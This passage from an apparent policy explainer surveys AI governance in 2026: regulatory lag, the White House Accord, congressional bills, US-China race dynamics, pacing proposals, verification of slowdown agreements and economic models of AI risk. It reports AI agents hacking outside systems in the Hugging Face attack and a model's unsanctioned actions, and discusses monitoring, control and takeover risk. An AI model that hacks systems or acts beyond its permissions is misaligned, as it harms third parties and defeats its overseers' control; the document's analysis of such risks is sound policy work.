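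Counting models is a rough measure, since companies decide when a model gets a new version number. The count of doublings given for the two states is probably too low. Using METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, the count is more than five for each. OpenAI also released GPT-5, a new generation, five days after the Act's duties began in Europe. If AI progress speeds up, a government can fall further behind even if it responds as quickly as before.

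### Washington in 2026

The federal government once moved quickly. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to share their safety test results with the government. The order relied on an existing law and needed no vote in Congress. It was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), a review from ASU's Future of Being Human initiative, treats the reversal as a sign of how easily competition can take priority over safety. An OpenAI research tool drafted the review, and Andrew Maynard edited it. In December 2025, Trump also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

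In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". He thought even the policies governments were beginning to adopt were at least a year behind the technology.

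Amodei also used Collingridge's argument to defend his earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices. By June he thought the evidence justified regulating frontier models like aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed.

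He expected AI might later need rules more like those for nuclear material, but he didn't want lawmakers to act before the evidence supported it. Three months later he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. His proposals became outdated in one summer, even though he had spent years thinking about the problem and had access to unreleased models. Legislatures usually move more slowly, and many would not have held a first hearing in that time.

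When journalists asked Trump on 10 September whether he worried about AI causing human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." He feared instead that the United States would lose its lead over China, which he put at about a year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

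webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
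- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The first layer covers training as well as released models, so it would apply to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the text has no deadline, no penalty and no level of danger at which a company must stop. Each company finds its own auditor, and the government doesn't check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI already did much of what the text describes.

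An internal safety team is useful only if executives listen to it. On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

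### Proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn.

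Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, even in its revised form. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous product off the market, but the rule would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack because it applies only to releases. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

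The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until mid-2028. At its recent rate, the Epoch index would rise about 21 points in those 18 months, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027 if nobody slows down, so on their forecast most of the law would take effect too late for the period it is meant to govern.

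The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again in the next one.

### Agreements between countries

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The declaration committed them to little beyond further talks. A year later, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

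The European Commission called for global AI rules in September 2026, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi.

The most concrete step between the United States and China is a hotline for AI incidents. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, US officials could explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation. A hotline would be valuable, but it would not slow development or make models safer. It also requires somebody to know what has happened, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

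China says it wants international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Hosting it would also increase China's influence, so the offer is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. Only negotiations could show whether it would, and Trump's refusal makes those less likely.

### Faster tools

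Governments can act within months when they don't need a new law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored access about four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them a way to object.

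Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, also without waiting for legislation. As a result, the government had staff who could discover Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in 2026, though the institute has no power to block a model.

China published draft rules for public generative AI services in April 2023 and put them into force that August. No Western legislature has moved nearly as fast. China was faster partly because it lacks protections that slow other countries, namely opposition parties that can block rules and independent courts that can strike them down. The rules also focused more on keeping content politically acceptable than on preventing loss of control over AI.

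Marchant recommends "soft law", meaning standards, codes of conduct and other measures that no authority can directly enforce. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law is quicker to write and change, but it often fails. Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

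Voluntary rules that work are usually enforced indirectly. Leading journals, for instance, publish stem cell research only if the scientists have followed agreed standards. Once a practice has become normal in an industry, courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring it, and insurers can refuse to cover the company. The White House Accord could gain some force this way. If a model caused serious damage, a victim's lawyer could ask why the company had skipped an audit that its chief executive had promised.

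Liability is of limited use against extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full harm. Existing regulatory powers are also limited. Italy had grounds to act on personal data under privacy law, but that law does not address whether a model might escape its developer's control.

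### The case against hurrying

Some people think that governments should stop trying to keep up. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that keeping up is impossible and that trying to do so overwhelms staff and budgets. Hurried rules can also last for decades. A law written for one technology tends to assume that the technology will not change, and in the book edited by Marchant and colleagues, Lyria Bennett Moses warns that narrow rules may unfairly benefit narrow groups. A small company may not survive a bad rule that its larger competitors can afford lawyers to deal with.

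Amodei shares part of this worry. He thinks slow regulators could hold back the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which typically take seven or eight years to get approved. If AI finds many more promising drugs, it could overwhelm agencies built for a slower pace. He therefore wants stricter rules for frontier models but faster approval for many of the things people make with them.

The first draft of the EU's AI Act largely missed general-purpose models, which supports the objection about errors. The objection about overloaded regulators is weaker for frontier AI, which has few developers. A small expert agency could monitor six companies, even if monitoring every business that uses a chatbot would always be beyond it.

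Waiting can favour large companies too. When the government writes no rules, the biggest developers write them, and under the accord six of them will meet regularly to set the industry's standards. Waiting is also riskier when the possible harm is permanent. Legislators can repeal a clumsy reporting rule within a few years, and it would have cost little. That is a good argument for acting early on duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test models. The argument is much weaker for a rule that stops a company from training a model, which could be very expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

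## Whether to speed up mitigation or slow down AI

There are four main proposals for closing the gap between AI and its safeguards. Some people want much more safety work and better defences, without limits on AI itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want society to get better at absorbing damage, whatever AI turns out to do. Amodei wants companies to develop AI more slowly, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wants them to stop their largest training runs. Nearly everyone who wants a slowdown also wants more safety work, so the main dispute is whether that work can succeed if AI keeps developing at its present speed.

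### More safety work and better defences

A company or country can speed up mitigation without waiting for its rivals to agree, and some of the work is cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that OpenAI could do the kind of testing that outside evaluators now do for about $25 million a year, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs thought the full cost, including delay and added complexity, would be about 1 percent of the cost of training.

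The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks society should spend far more on reducing AI risk. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth over $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that in most of the cases he tried, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on this, even counting only the benefit to people alive today. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, or about 270 times the cost of employing the world's 1,100 safety workers at $1 million each. The result depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows.

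Some of that money could go to defensive technology. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up inventions that help defenders more than attackers. Software is promising because a defender can use AI to find a security hole before an attacker does. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hugging Face used AI to fight back against its intruders. Biological threats are harder to defend against because a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, while a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in hours. Still, companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and better ventilation can slow an outbreak indoors.

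Money can't speed up every kind of mitigation. Researchers who want to know whether a training method still works on the next generation of models have to wait for that generation, and a hospital can't replace all its old software in a week. Safety research can also speed up AI by making it more useful. Christiano's method of training models on people's ratings came out of work on making AI follow human wishes, and it helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT.

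### Resilience without forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk too unreliable to guide policy. In the surveys, medians for roughly similar outcomes ranged from 0.38 to 25 percent, which gives their view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help in many futures, such as backup systems, disease surveillance and protection for employees who report dangers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for technology that helps society withstand disruption from AI and recover from it. For example, a power station that its staff can run by hand is useful whether the attacker is a rogue agent, a criminal or a foreign army.

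They also argue against confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Such limits get harder to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls. If everyone depends on the same few models, one fault can also affect everyone at once.

Nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience has to stop a disaster before it causes one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an AI would have to overcome many obstacles before causing a catastrophe, and that strengthening those obstacles makes every later stage less likely. This is a good answer for the agents of 2026, which a cautious volunteer could stop. It is much weaker for a system that is better than people at getting around obstacles, or for one that people have put in charge of a power station because it does the job better than they do.

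Preparing to slow down doesn't require a forecast either, because a country that can slow AI development can still decide later that it doesn't need to. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this preparation "building the brakes". *Pacing the Frontier*, which was backed by AI company employees, calls for roughly the same thing.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. The first is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who would help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Without them, outsiders could hardly tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

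The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law can forbid rivals from jointly holding back their products. The third step is for democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance is verifiable.

In November, he set out five principles for a federal law:

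1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives them roughly the access that employees have.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer may not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
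5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions. Unlike Anthropic's October draft, the law would let states go further in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

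The fourth principle interrupts the loop in which each model immediately helps to build a better one. If a company finished a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would keep it out of capabilities research until 30 April, though staff could still test it or use it for safety research. The line between capabilities and safety research will be hard to police, because faster software for running experiments helps both.

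### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. METR agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had started work.

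According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. But one company can't slow the field by itself. The day before Amodei announced these changes, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI self-improvement.

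OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed shared safety standards and an evolving limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. No law or agreement yet requires any of these companies to slow down.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

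In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model's estimate and Amodei's description can both be right, since a delay can considerably weaken a company's competitive position while doing little to postpone the danger.

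Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was less polite. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants the driver to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### A pause or a ban

Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he says the companies blocked them for years and the country now needs something blunter. At a New York Times conference in November, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would exempt specialised systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. During the pause, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would use the time to make those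 models more reliable and secure and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, to give democracy a chance to catch up. Companies could still train new models in existing data centres, so the moratorium would take effect more slowly than Hendrycks's pause. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want is the most demanding proposal, because it would have to cover the whole world.

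Carlsmith makes the best argument for keeping a pause available. Suppose that in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if it slows AI development a great deal. Anyone who accepts this but rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. The argument doesn't show that the world is in one of them now. Carlsmith also supports serious technical safety research alongside restraint.

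Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, was on the same panel as Hendrycks and objected that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This overstates what a pause would need at first, because officials would have to watch only a few companies and their very large data centres. But as methods improve, smaller groups will be able to train equally dangerous models, and a government that wanted to stop them all would have to watch many more people. Carlsmith also worries that whoever gains the authority to hold back AI everywhere would have a dangerous amount of power.

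A pause in one country also raises the question of competition with China. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

### The race as a two-player game

Axios describes the competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this description may make the situation sound worse than it is.

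In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, and at 60 percent if its rival builds it first, because it trusts its own engineers more. If neither rushes, it puts the chance at 10 percent. To turn this into a game, suppose each side values extinction at 0, a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40 and a shared future at 70. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The first number in each cell is the American score.

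| | China goes slowly | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| **United States rushes** | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If China goes slowly, the United States scores 63 by also going slowly and only 50 by rushing, because winning isn't worth the extra risk of extinction. If China rushes, the United States scores 33 by rushing and 16 by going slowly. China faces the same payoffs, so the situation is stable when both go slowly or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares if they doubt each other. With these numbers, going slowly is the better choice if the other side is at least 57 percent likely to do the same.

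The game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma if the players see less danger. Suppose both think that rushing carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, whoever wins, and that going slowly carries a 1 percent risk. If the rival goes slowly, rushing now scores 95 and going slowly scores 69. If the rival rushes, rushing scores about 67 and going slowly scores 38. Each side will rush, even though both would do slightly better by agreeing not to.

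So governments' beliefs about the danger can matter as much as their trust in each other. Trump has said he has no worries about extinction, which suggests he sees something closer to the second game. A leader who sees no danger may not even want an agreement.

### If the American lead is six months

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese companies. If the American companies stop for nine months and the Chinese companies continue at the same speed, China ends up three months ahead. If the American companies work at half speed for nine months instead, they lose four and a half months of their lead and remain six weeks ahead.

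*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei giving two reasons why losing the lead to China would matter. First, Chinese projects would take the misalignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Second, even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

The subtraction assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, which is probably false. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their output. If a third of their speed comes from this and a stop leaves them nothing new to copy, they will make six months' progress in nine months, and the two sides will finish level. *America First* makes a similar case from a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, and concludes that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The slowdown wouldn't be immediate, because Chinese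 developers could keep learning from existing models for a while.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which is not the lead people are measuring. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. If it gave up its lead and then returned to full speed, it would gain nearly a month on its rival every month. It could also match Chinese research with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

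Parrack writes that this could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept competing with one another, or if export controls collapsed. A lead in models is also worth little if a rival can steal the weights, so time spent on security may protect more of the lead than it uses up. Rushing can also cause delays, as it did at OpenAI, where failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already taken weeks or months.

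Bauschard questions what it means for the United States or China to lead in AI. One might have the better model while the other has more factories, robots or working weapons, and a higher ranking matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. A large American lead could also be dangerous, because if Chinese leaders expected it to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before then. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

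Lifland accepts the constraint but draws the opposite conclusion. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research immediately, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

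Amodei would lengthen the lead by holding China back. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. This makes his third step harder. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a hostile reply from the Chinese commerce ministry. Experts in the state-run *Global Times* said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

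### What verifying an agreement would require

In the stag hunt, each side needs good reason to believe the other is going slowly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American officials to raise loss of control and pacing at their September talks with China, but did not expect a treaty. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, wants the two governments to start preparing verification methods now, so the methods are ready if they later decide to use them.

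The parties to a slowdown agreement would first have to decide what to limit. Computing power is easier to measure than capability. Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could keep a register of who bought them and where they are. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. They might be able to do this without learning the company's secrets, by reading tamper-resistant records from the chips or rerunning small samples of the work.

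Inspectors would not need to find every hidden chip, because a small secret site would take too long to finish a large training run. If a forbidden run takes three months on 100,000 chips, a site with 5,000 would need five years. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same site could finish the run in less than seven months. An agreement would therefore have to tighten its limits over time or restrict research into better methods, which is harder to observe than a data centre.

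A waiting period is even harder to verify, because a company could break it without using any extra chips. Someone would have to see which model each team was using and for what. Embedded evaluators could do this inside American companies. China would have to admit comparable inspectors, and each country would fear that the other's inspectors were spies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Chemical Weapons Convention show that rival states can accept inspections. Carlsmith also mentions the cruder safeguard of countries building their data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

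### When a delay makes AI safer

Time lowers the risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and that each month of work removes 3 percent of the remaining risk. Six months would cut it to about 17 percent and two years to just under 10. If each month removed 15 percent instead, six months would cut the risk to below 8 percent. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about this rate. Amodei expects a year or two to help greatly, while Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to aligning a superintelligence.

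AI capabilities could jump after a pause in training, because companies could go on inventing better methods and building data centres during it. At its recent rate, the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year. After a one-year pause, developers might make up most of those points within a month or two. Safety researchers would then have had an extra year with the old models but almost no time with the intermediate ones, so they might miss the stage at which new problems first appeared.

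Carlsmith calls this build-up an "overhang", and it is one reason to slow research and the growth of computing power along with training. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on rules that take effect only once a model crosses a danger threshold. Sanders's moratorium would also reduce the overhang, even though it would not restrict the models that companies can already train.

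A limited delay is probably most useful just before AI becomes able to take over, because the models researchers can study then are the most similar to the dangerous ones. But nobody knows when that will be, so a company that saves its whole delay for that point may start it too late.

### Economic models of the best speed

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) calculates how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest version, AI makes income grow at a rate *g* per year and carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI after *T* years, which ends both the growth and the danger. The chance of surviving until then is e^(−*δT*), and society chooses *T* to maximize that chance multiplied by people's wellbeing.

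The best time to stop using AI is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's spending, reaches *g*/*δ*, the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the value of a year of life at about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra spending, and its value eventually reaches 10, when it is best to stop.

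| Value of extra income | Yearly risk | Years of AI use | Income at the end | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same wellbeing | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the last | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Either of these | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

The result depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming very rich. In the second case, wellbeing has a ceiling not far above today's level, so even unlimited income would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven. Doubling the yearly risk lowers *g*/*δ* to 5, which rules out using AI at all in either case.

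Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also cure diseases and lengthen their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. Someone who expected AI to double their remaining years, and cared about nothing else, would accept almost a 50 percent chance of dying immediately.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly to adopt a risky technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, the technology makes businesses more productive but may cause great harm, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no disaster occurs, so there is less to undo if the technology proves harmful.

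They also found that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity. Left to themselves, businesses adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause.

Neither model settles how fast to develop AI. Jones assumes a constant yearly risk that safety work can't reduce, so his model can't show what a delay is worth. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for learning, but their model concerns the spread of a technology through the economy, and a company can lose control of an AI system before any other business has adopted it. The case for holding back would also be weaker if people could learn about the danger only by using AI, though they could still start with the safest uses.

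### The cost of waiting

Slowing down AI could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would have saved 10 million people during a year's delay, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. Even if AI could have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would lower both figures.

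This is consistent with the large risks that people accept in Jones's model when AI lengthens their lives, because Jones compares having AI with not having it. Someone who would take a 30 percent risk for a cure they could get in no other way would be foolish to take it today if the same cure would be available next year at a risk of 25 percent. Waiting is better only if it lowers the risk. If researchers learned nothing during the year, people would die waiting for the cure without making it any safer for others.

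A slowdown may also harm patients less than these figures assume. New drugs must still go through years of trials, so delaying frontier models by six months would not necessarily delay every treatment by six months. Hendrycks would exempt specialised scientific systems from his pause, and he says frontier developers other than Google assign few people to healthcare. But a general model might make discoveries that no specialised one could.

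The economic cost of slowing down depends heavily on how suddenly companies do it. Axios reported in the summer that about 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that about a third of the country's wealth was in those same shares. An unexpected indefinite pause could destroy much of that wealth, including the savings of people who don't use AI. A waiting period that investors knew about in advance would do much less damage, because companies could keep selling their existing models.
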